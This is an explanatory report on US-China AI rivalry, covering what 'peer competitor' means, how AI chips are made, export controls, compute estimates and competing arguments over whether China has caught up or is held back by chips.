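# China, the United States and AI: chip self-reliance, export controls and the peer-competitor question

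## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

China and the United States are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2022 they have been in open dispute over the chips that AI depends on. The US government restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. China's government wants Chinese firms to design and make such chips without foreign parts, machines or software, a goal that officials and analysts call self-reliance. *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026), a report by Germany's international broadcaster DW, puts the state's spending on domestic chip production at hundreds of billions of dollars. China's leaders also want the country to lead the world in AI.

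Officials, researchers and company executives disagree about whether this effort makes China a "peer competitor" of the United States. They disagree partly about facts, such as how many working chips a Chinese factory produces, and partly about what "peer" means, a term US military planners used well before anyone applied it to AI.

### What "peer competitor" means

*The Emergence of Peer Competitors* (Szayna, Byman and colleagues, 2001) framed the term "peer competitor". The study, from RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, called the possible rise of such a rival probably the most important long-term planning problem for the Department of Defense. Its framework distinguishes the hegemon, the dominant global power, from a proto-peer, a state that is not yet a peer but could become one. A proto-peer becomes a peer competitor when it is strong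 enough to put the outcome of a sustained contest with the hegemon in doubt. A state weaker than the hegemon can meet this threshold, but a country that starts well and cannot replace what it uses up does not.

The hegemon can try to slow the proto-peer's growth or to change its intentions. Szayna and colleagues warned that too confrontational a policy risks making an enemy of a state that might have stayed neutral, while too conciliatory a policy may speed a competitor's growth. They also modelled how sensitive the hegemon is to errors of perception. US chip policy involves the same choice, so misjudging whether China is a peer could do harm in either direction.

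RAND analysts Dobbins, Shatz and Wyne (2018), in *Russia Is a Rogue, Not a Peer*, described China as a peer competitor seeking to shape an international order that it could aspire to dominate. They relied mainly on levels and trends in population, economic output and military spending. In 2017 China's economy stood at $12.24 trillion, against $19.39 trillion for the United States and $1.58 trillion for Russia, though output per head was only $8,800 in China and $59,500 in the United States. Most of their comparisons are between China and Russia, so they are stronger evidence that China is in a different class from Russia than that it is a match for the United States.

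The Pentagon has preferred other terms. The Washington Examiner opinion article *It's time to retire the term 'near-peer' competitor* argues that "near-peer" implies a state with similar capabilities that never quite stands on an equal footing, and that China has outgrown the description. According to *Defining Pacing Threats and Challenges to Homeland Defense and Security*, by Carlson, Bouffard and Burke, Defense Secretary Mark Esper called China the "pacing threat" in July 2020, and the 2022 National Defense Strategy called it the "pacing challenge". Carlson and colleagues found no official definition of either phrase and proposed their own, under which a pacing challenge is an adversary that puts US influence, position and power at meaningful risk without being an immediate military threat. A country could fit that description and still be certain to lose a long contest, so the RAND threshold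 is harder to meet.

### Three readings of the term when the contest is over AI

RAND's analysts were thinking of whole states and their armed forces. Applied to AI, "peer" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. This report distinguishes them to avoid confusing those arguments, though the distinction comes from neither RAND nor the Pentagon.

Parity of power is closest to the original sense. It holds if nobody could confidently predict which country would win a long contest involving AI among other instruments. A country can offset weakness in one component with strength in another, such as electricity. DW cites an estimate by the market-intelligence firm ICIS that China will have some 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, while a strained grid may soon limit data centres in the United States. China could then run more chips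 to make up for their lower efficiency and accept the higher power bill.

Parity of access holds if neither country has an AI capability that the other lacks for long. The natural measure is the capability lag, the time between a US model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. It makes no difference whether the follower did its own research, bought foreign chips, trained a model on the outputs of a rival's model (distillation), or downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can freely copy and run. How long a lag is too long depends on the capability. A six-month delay matters little for a writing assistant but could matter a great deal for a system that finds flaws in an opponent's computer networks.

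Two countries have parity of supply if each can make what it needs. China is furthest behind on this measure, at least for the most advanced chips. Ryu Yongwook of the National University of Singapore told DW that China was "nowhere near" self-sufficiency in chips. China is stronger in legacy chips, the older and simpler kinds used in cars, industrial equipment and household electronics. The Rhodium Group, a think tank that studies China, puts China's share of the world market for legacy chips at roughly 30%.

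A country can do well on one reading and badly on another. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the best-known case. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on the H800, a chip that the US company Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US restrictions. Because the hardware was American, those models provide evidence about access but very little about supply.

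### How an AI chip comes about

Several separate industries contribute to an AI chip and the data centre around it, and different companies lead each.

| Step | What it contributes | Leader | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The layout of the circuits | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei, with its Ascend chips |
| Fabrication | The logic die, which does the arithmetic | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
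| Lithography machines | The equipment that prints circuits on silicon | ASML (Netherlands) | No seller of the most advanced type |
| Memory | Fast storage beside the logic die | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | CXMT |
| Packaging | One working device out of several pieces of silicon | TSMC | Huawei's domestic packaging partners |
| Data-centre systems | Links that let many chips work as one | Nvidia | Huawei |

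The leader is American only in the first and last rows. Nvidia owns no chip factory and sends its designs to TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips designed by other firms. The United States therefore also fails a strict test of parity of supply. Its advantage is that its suppliers are in friendly countries and will sell to it.

The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds up the circuits in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps turn the pattern into physical structures. After many layers, the foundry cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. "Chip" can mean one die or the finished device that contains several.

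A foundry's process node is the generation of chipmaking technology that determines how finely it can print circuits. Each node is named by a number of nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means more transistors, the tiny switches that make up a circuit, in the same area. These numbers are now labels more than measurements, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, gives about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for N3P, a 3-nanometre-class process at TSMC, and 113 million for N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production. With twice the density, a designer can fit roughly twice as many arithmetic circuits on a die of the same size.

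SMIC is held back by its lack of access to the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, at 193 nanometres. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. A foundry with DUV machines can print finer lines by exposing the same layer several times with different patterns, but each extra exposure slows production, costs money and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade, and thinks China's own advanced lithography machines will probably not arrive until after 2030.

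A printed die may also fail to work. The share that works is called the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects fall at random on the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A has no defects with a probability of about e^(−D×A). With one defect per five square centimetres, for example, 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Those are the approximate sizes of the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C of 2025 and its successor, the Ascend 950, respectively. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the smaller die, since many of the older dies reportedly came from TSMC and the new chip depends much more on SMIC.

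Ordinary memory delivers data to the logic die too slowly for large AI models. Leading chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked vertically right beside the logic die and connected to it by thousands of very short wires. Memory and logic share an interposer, usually another piece of silicon that contains only wiring. Packaging joins these parts into one device. It also lets manufacturers get around the size limit of a single die, about 850 square millimetres, by combining several dies. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If a single joint fails, the manufacturer can lose every good die in the package.

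China has depended on foreign firms for most of these steps. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. CXMT was increasing its HBM production in 2026, but at the start of the year it made too little to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips.

Data centre operators link the finished processors into larger systems. Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 processors in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 across 16 racks, and the larger number partly compensates for the weaker performance of each chip. Epoch AI regards linking processors as arguably the area where Huawei competes best.

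### Why training and running models both need compute

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts its training data well. A standard estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, one H100 would need more than 470 years to train this model, and 10,000 working together would need about 17 days. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, take tens of thousands of chips to train, and at that scale a growing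 share of the time is spent moving data between chips.

Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes far less arithmetic per token than training, but the work recurs with every request. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes all of the user's text at once, and the speed of the logic die is usually the limit. In the second, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and memory speed is the limit because the chip must read the parameters from memory again for each token. If the 100 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can read them 40 times a second, so it can produce at most 40 tokens a second for a single user. At 1.6 terabytes a second, the limit is 16. Serving many users with each read raises the total, but the limit for each user is why HBM matters so much. These are the memory speeds of two versions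 of the Ascend 950. Huawei intends the slower one, which probably contains no HBM, for prefill.

A country short of compute may be unable to train the largest models, or it may train good ones but be unable to offer them to everyone who wants to use them.

Analysts compare countries' compute in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than chip counts, because one chip may do many times the work of another. The conversion uses total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in the calculation. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. The faster version of the Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. An H100 scores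 about twice that, so the Ascend counts as about half an H100e.

Huawei's AI chip output looks much smaller relative to Nvidia's when measured in H100e than in number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In H100e, the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. However, H100e measures only arithmetic speed on paper and leaves out memory and software. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 but only twice the memory bandwidth of the Ascend 950's faster version, so for some inference work the gap is narrower than the H100e figures suggest. But Huawei's software is less mature, and Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's chips probably perform worse in use than their H100e figure implies.

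### The contest so far

China's plans for chips and AI predate the American restrictions. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for a national chip industry in 2014, and the industrial plan Made in China 2025 followed in May 2015. A 2017 plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The US government mostly restricted particular firms until October 2022, when it began restricting the compute behind frontier AI, and it added more controls in 2023 and 2024, as Jin and colleagues recount. DeepSeek released R1, an open model, in January 2025 and drew worldwide attention to Chinese models. The Chinese start-up Moonshot released another open model, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

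People who accept all these dates draw three different conclusions. Some think China is already a peer competitor because its models and research are close enough to the American ones that the US can no longer safely assume a lasting advantage. Others think China is a strong second, held back by chips, and that its good models hide a shortage of compute whose effects will show over time. A third group thinks the two countries are pursuing different goals. In this view, American companies are spending on the most capable systems they can build, while China concentrates on cheaper, practical AI for industry that can run on domestic chips, so a single ranking measures China against a goal it has not put first.

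## The case that China is already a peer competitor

People were calling China a peer in AI years before Chinese models came close to the best American ones. At first they cited the breadth of China's effort: its researchers, data, companies and users. Since July 2026, the best-known version of the claim has rested on the quality of Chinese models. The two arguments support different meanings of "peer", and a reader can accept one and reject the other.

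### The argument from breadth

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was an early and prominent supporter of this view. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, quote his 2017 forecast that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and be better by 2025. But when China published its national AI plan that summer, some people in the US military and Silicon Valley scoffed, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security.

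Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison set out the full argument in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020). They rejected the label "near-peer" and called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in both commercial and national security uses of AI. They grouped their evidence under six headings.

| Kind of evidence | Examples Allison and Schmidt gave |
|---|---|
| Products | WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China; Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States |
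| Financial markets | Chinese start-ups received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018; American firms received 40% |
| Research | China filed more AI patents and was gaining in highly cited papers |
| Competitions | Chinese students had won 84 gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics; Americans had won 52 |
| Talent | China produced 185,000 computer science graduates a year; the United States produced 65,000 |
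| National environment | Chinese people willing to share personal data outnumbered the unwilling by five to one; Americans were evenly split |

Allison and Schmidt did not think that China was ahead overall. They expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for about five years, after which China would quickly pass it. China would have the advantage if progress in the 2020s came mainly from applying existing methods, because that work needs large amounts of good data. Breakthroughs like deep learning would favor the United States, because US companies employed half of the world's leading AI researchers and could recruit from every country. They used "peer" to mean that either country could win, which is close to RAND's definition.

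They also expected the United States to lead in advanced semiconductors for another decade, but gave this little weight because "brain power matters more than computing power".

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Schmidt chaired, said in its 2021 final report that China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to become the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. This was a weaker claim than saying that China had already caught up. *The Great Tech Rivalry* (December 2021), by Allison, Klyman and colleagues, compared the two countries in six technologies and repeated Schmidt's "full-spectrum" phrase for AI. It also restated the condition about breakthroughs, this time naming hardware as well as algorithms.

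These documents are not fully independent of one another. Schmidt co-wrote the essay, chaired the commission, reviewed the 2021 paper by Allison and colleagues, and was that paper's source for the claim that China was a peer. Some of the evidence also shifted in America's favor between the essay and the paper. The number of Chinese firms among the twenty most valuable internet companies fell from nine in the essay to seven in the paper. The top ten AI start-ups were evenly split between the two countries in the essay, but seven were American in the paper.

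The breadth argument did badly in its first large test, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some experts then put the United States three years or more ahead, as Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. Allison and Schmidt had described a narrow lead only two years earlier. Their indicators came mostly from mobile payments, face recognition and speech recognition, where a large home market helps greatly. Language models depend much more on compute, which their argument had discounted.

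The United States introduced export controls at about the same time, in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces them partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. A warning that China would overtake the United States through talent and data thus helped produce a policy aimed at China's chips.

### The argument from model quality

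After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, the American lead that had opened in 2022 shrank to months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In one widely used comparison, K3 trailed only the two newest American models, and it cost less per task than either. Within days of the release, Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, published "China has caught up in frontier AI". The conventional view had put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind, but Fedasiuk wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*).

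His claim is narrower than Allison and Schmidt's. It is only about what the best models can do, so it would hold even if China had fewer users, worse chips and a less capable army.

Whether the result will last depends partly on how Moonshot achieved it. If K3 owes its quality to distillation, Moonshot needs an American model to copy and will always be somewhat behind, and American companies could widen the gap by blocking the copying. Dean Ball of OpenAI and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution both said that distillation could not account for K3's performance, although OpenAI had reason to favour that explanation. By contrast, McGuire stressed in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, that all three leading US labs and the White House have accused Chinese companies of distillation on a massive scale, and that K3 often gives its name as Anthropic's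 Claude. Both views could be right, since a model can owe something to distillation and still require a great deal of original engineering.

Other observers accepted that the gap had narrowed but thought it was more than a few weeks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggested three to five months, and *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* suggested at least four, with a best guess of six. Two months later, Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". Fedasiuk was less certain than his title suggests, telling Chow in the week after K3 appeared, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

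He also thought that if Chinese models kept improving, the contest would shift from building frontier AI to deploying it, as The Washington Post reported in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (2026). A company can match the best models and still be unable to serve everyone who wants to use its own. Moonshot, for example, had just stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could keep serving existing ones.

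The gap may become harder to measure. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (October 2026), Fedasiuk expected that China's most powerful models would not remain freely downloadable. Outside researchers can test an open-weight model as they like, but they can test a closed one only as far as the company allows.

### The return of breadth

Supporters have since revived the older argument with different evidence. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. Few people had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025, and eighteen months later the leading Chinese model came from another company. On this view, US measures against any one Chinese lab would achieve little. But the labs draw on the same limited supply of chips, so a shortage would affect them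 all at once.

American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026) bases the claim on scale and price. In this account, only China and the United States can bring together enough talent, data, energy and compute to compete at the frontier. China became a peer in other industries by selling good-enough products at very low prices, and it could do the same in AI. This analogy with manufacturing is a reason to take cheaper, slightly weaker models seriously, but it holds only if most customers do not need the best model.

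### The premises and the readings they support

The argument from breadth has four steps:

1. Countries gain power from AI mainly by using it throughout the economy and the armed forces.
2. Doing so depends more on talent, data, companies and government support than on the best chips.
3. China matches or leads the United States in most of these, and its position is improving.
4. Nobody can therefore be confident that the United States would win a long contest.

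The conclusion is that China and the United States are equal in power. The second step of the argument is the most open to challenge, because running AI for a whole economy takes a lot of compute.

The argument from model quality is shorter:

1. The advantage a country gets from AI depends on having models close to the best available.
2. Chinese labs now match American models within weeks or a few months, and could continue to do so without copying them.
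3. The United States therefore cannot count on keeping an important AI capability to itself for long.

This supports parity of access, but it supports parity of power only if China can also run its models on a comparable scale. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) rejected that assumption more than a year before K3. It argued that a country with less total compute can still train competitive models, because training takes only a fraction of the compute American companies have, but that such a country cannot deploy AI as widely or try as many approaches.

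Neither argument supports the claim that China's chip supply equals that of the United States. Allison and Schmidt conceded that the United States led in advanced chips, and DeepSeek built its best-known models with American chips.

### Net resources and the speed of catching up

Political scientists had criticised similar claims about China's overall power. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley argued that gross measures such as total economic output exaggerate the strength of populous countries because they leave out costs. A state uses resources for production and for feeding, educating, caring for, policing and protecting its people, and it can use only what is left to compete with a rival. Nineteenth-century China had one of the world's largest economies by gross output and still lost repeatedly to Britain and Japan.

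Net resources are hard to measure directly, so Beckley roughly approximated them by multiplying gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per head. In the 2017 figures that Dobbins and colleagues used, China's GDP was 63% of the American total, but multiplying by GDP per head ($8,800 against $59,500) reduces China's score to about 9% of the American one. Because the formula is equivalent to GDP squared divided by population, a China with the same GDP as the United States and four times as many people would score only a quarter as much.

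The objection weakens parts of the 2020 essay. Allison and Schmidt noted that China had about four times as many graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the United States, 1.3 million a year against 300,000. But China also had about four times as many people, so the two countries produced these graduates at nearly the same rate per person. China's larger population also inflates comparisons of app users.

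Low average productivity is less damaging for frontier research, which depends more on the total number of talented people. A lab in Beijing needs a few thousand very good engineers and enough compute, and low productivity elsewhere in the country does not make its engineers worse. Once one lab has found a better training method, others can use it at little cost. Allison and Schmidt also argued that AI helps the Communist Party to control 1.4 billion people. If so, AI could reduce one of the costs that Beckley subtracts, though they did not put it in his terms.

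Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth raised a different difficulty in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016). They assessed economic, military and technological capacity separately and argued that the technological gap is the slowest to close. Earlier challengers were usually near the leading state's technological level when they began to compete with it. China started much further behind, and modern weapons are so complex that a state cannot simply buy the ability to design and operate them. In their view, China would therefore have an economy large enough to support a superpower decades before it became one.

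Supporters of the peer claim answer that AI spreads faster than earlier military technology. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons and kept the details secret. Allison and Schmidt pointed out that private companies and universities developed AI, and that both countries' armed forces are adapting commercial products. Chinese companies have also been quick to imitate foreign advances. In 2017 AlphaGo Master, from the Google-owned lab DeepMind, beat the Go champion Ke Jie, and a program from the Chinese company Tencent beat him eight months later. The gap between American and Chinese language models has also narrowed since 2022.

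This reply is convincing for models but weak for the chipmaking equipment they depend on. EUV lithography machines, which China still cannot make, are the kind of technology Brooks and Wohlforth had in mind. Armed forces that download a model still have to test it, connect it to their systems and train people to use it. The reply also weakens the case that China is a peer. If AI spreads quickly, many other countries can soon have a good model too, so having one shows less about a country's own strength.

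### Evidence that would count against the view

The argument from model quality would fail if Chinese models fell further behind over several releases in a row. A single strong American model would not be enough, because the gap normally widens when a US lab releases a model and narrows when a Chinese lab responds. The argument would also fail if Chinese models did much worse on new, unpublished tests than on familiar ones, or fell behind once American companies had effectively blocked distillation. It would be weaker if American labs kept stronger models for their own use, since comparisons of public releases would then understate the US lead.

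The argument from breadth has to be tested by how AI is used. Supporters would have to give it up if China kept its advantages in graduates, data and number of companies for years while its businesses and armed forces got clearly less out of AI than their American counterparts. A lasting shortage of compute that forced Chinese labs to turn away customers and abandon large training runs would be particularly strong evidence against it, because the argument assumes that chips matter less than people.

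## The case that China is a strong second, held back by chips

Many American analysts accept most of Allison and Schmidt's evidence of China's strengths but still think China is behind, because they give more weight to compute. McGuire (2025), a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the American edge "rests on one foundation", access to advanced computing power. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that China had world-class engineers and enormous energy resources, but that compute would probably be decisive.

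Members of Congress have taken up the argument. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, opened an April 2026 hearing by calling it essential to keep "a decisive lead" (Rosen 2026, *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*). One witness, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, called compute the most important input to winning.

The fullest statement of this view comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its *2028* (2026) put American models at least several months ahead in May 2026 and argued that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain from restrictions on them. Its emphasis on chips also reflects what governments can do, since export rules can restrict China's access to chips but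 cannot remove its engineers. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable" factor.

On this view, China is second only while it is short of chips. Anthropic thinks that with free access to American compute, China would have had everything it needed to match or overtake the United States. People who hold this view think China does not match the United States in chip supply or in power, but is close to having equal access to compute, which can still be prevented.

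### From compute to leadership

The argument is that more compute lets a lab train larger models, run more experiments, give its models longer to reason and serve more customers, whose payments buy more compute. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

The link from compute to larger and better models is the strongest. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei explained it through scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as labs put more resources into training. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. McGuire adds that the compute in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a lab that began level with the leaders and did not expand would have less than 6% of their compute after two years.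 But scaling laws compare models that use similar methods, and a lab with better methods can beat one with a bigger budget.

The evidence that compute produces better methods is more mixed. Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute", since labs find them by running experiments. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in 2026 that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. The source is The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), a translation of a leaked record that he has not confirmed. Both claims can be true at different stages of research, because a researcher can try an idea on a small model but needs a large run to find out whether it works at full size.

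More compute also lets a model reason longer about each question. Since 2024, labs have trained models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, which Amodei says greatly improves their results in mathematics and coding. Each extra token uses more compute. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society account of an AI conference in Shanghai, judged that linking many weaker Huawei chips is a workable way to train models but does much less to lower the cost per token. A Chinese lab that relies on such chips therefore pays more for the same amount of reasoning. Nobody has shown how much better Chinese models would become if that cost fell.

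The last link, from customers to revenue and back to compute, is the weakest part of the argument that chips are holding China back. McGuire reported in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies cannot get enough chips. Moonshot's decision to turn away new subscribers in July 2026 fits that explanation. But Graylin and colleagues found that AI text services earn little inside China, where customers are reluctant to pay. Kyle Chan, testifying to Moolenaar's committee, blamed the labs' compute shortage on limited capital as well as export controls. Even if the supply of chips were unlimited, many Chinese labs would struggle to pay for them.

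In January 2025, Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. They might then use those systems to build better ones, which he thought could, but would not necessarily, give them a lasting lead. The argument is much less urgent for anyone who expects such systems later, a point Brookings makes in the title of *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*.

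### What Chinese developers have said

Liang made the best-known statement about the shortage in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that Chinese labs might need four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result, with a factor of two due to model design and training methods and another factor of two due to less efficient use of data. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* cites a similar estimate from Liang as an effect of American chip restrictions, but in the 2024 interview he was describing a shortage of know-how, which imported chips would not fix.

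CSIS quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, as saying in May 2025 that a lack of graphics cards and computing resources was the most severe problem, and that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in the short term.

On 10 January 2026 several leading developers discussed the gap at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. He said American labs put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, while his own side used most of its compute just to meet its delivery commitments. He put the chance that the leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20%, and called that "already very optimistic".

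The other speakers gave different reasons for China's position. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu, said the gap might still be widening. He argued that the success of China's open models makes its position look better than it is, because most American models are closed. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was fairly optimistic that a Chinese company could lead. He named lithography as a bottleneck but thought China's core problem might be a lack of people willing to take risks on new approaches. The discussion is good evidence that Chinese developers thought they were behind, but weaker evidence that they all blamed chips.

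The bluntest statement, and the least certain, comes from minutes of the DeepSeek investor meeting, which the Chinese outlet Yicai reported on in July 2026. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang quotes Liang as attributing all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. The minutes put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute. According to the minutes, the largest models use roughly 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions in China's most advanced models, and DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

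Bloomberg could not verify the remarks. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports, which suggests that a real meeting leaked but does not confirm any particular figure. Liang was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress a shortage of resources, though admitting to a lag of more than a year was unlikely to attract investors. The Low Down's version also contradicts the claim that compute explains the whole gap, because in it Liang says that Chinese labs trail in high-quality labelled data because they started later, and that neither money nor chips limits how fast they can catch up.

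After talking to people at the Shanghai conference that month, Graylin called the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Labs still wanted better chips, but they had reorganised their work to manage without them, which took a considerable amount of engineers' time.

### The efficiency objection

Chinese labs have come close to American ones with far less compute, which counts against the view that compute decides the contest. DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model at about $6 million. Followers also save money because they can read the published methods and skip many of the leaders' failed experiments. Yao said that once a new approach exists, Chinese teams can use "very few GPUs" (the processors used for AI) and improve on it in some areas.

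Amodei replied that the $6 million covered one training run but not the research behind it. He cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. By those figures, DeepSeek was never very short of compute. According to the 2026 minutes, however, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 such chips, most delivered in the previous two months. If that is right, DeepSeek built its earlier models with much less compute than Amodei supposed, and the objection is stronger than he allowed.

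His second reply, which does not depend on DeepSeek's chip count, is that an efficiency gain helps the richer side too. Companies usually build better models with such gains rather than use fewer chips. In his example, a method that doubles the value of each dollar adds about six points at any budget. The $10 million lab goes from 40% to 46%, the $100 million lab from 60% to 66%, and the gap stays at 20 points. The gap stays the same only if the richer lab learns the method, but DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them.

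By a rough calculation, a lab that always has one-twentieth of the leader's compute should be about 13 to 18 months behind. The calculation assumes that both labs' compute grows 4.2-fold a year and that better methods, available to both, cut the compute needed for a given level of ability fourfold a year. The fourfold figure is Amodei's guess for the overall trend, and it may include some gains from hardware. The follower matches the leader's old model after L years, where (4.2 × 4)^L = 20, so the lag is about 13 months. With the slower improvement of 1.68-fold a year that Amodei's team estimated in 2020, the lag is about 18 months.

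Those results are very close to the 12 to 18 months in the DeepSeek minutes, so exceptional efficiency isn't needed to explain DeepSeek's position. But the calculation is also evidence against the idea that a compute advantage automatically produces a growing lead. If the American advantage stays at 20 to 1, the lag stays the same. At the faster rate of improvement, the advantage would have to grow to 200 to 1 to add another ten months to the lag.

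Kimi K3 did better than this calculation predicts for a lab with a twentieth of the leaders' compute. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that it was about five months behind. Moonshot may have had more compute than that, learned from American models' outputs, or done unusually good engineering.

### Deployment before benchmarks

Supporters of this view can accept that Chinese models score well and still expect the chip shortage to matter, because they share RAND's argument that a country with less compute cannot deploy AI as widely. scaling01 imagines a war in which the side with a million of the latest chips could run more copies of its models, and run them faster, than a side with older hardware. Lin's remark about delivery commitments suggests that Alibaba already had to choose between serving customers and doing research.

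McGuire also saw evidence abroad of China's chip shortage. In December 2025, he knew of no data centre outside China with a large AI chip cluster that a Chinese company owned and operated, while American cloud companies dominated the world market. But Graylin and colleagues report that a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from foreign customers. Labs that could barely run their models would have trouble expanding abroad unless they rented foreign chips.

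### How the view could fail

One of Amodei's predictions has done poorly so far. In January 2025 he said that several companies could build good reasoning models only because the technique was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as training costs rose. Eighteen months later, Moonshot reported that its K3 model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then less than two months old, on 30 of 35 benchmarks.

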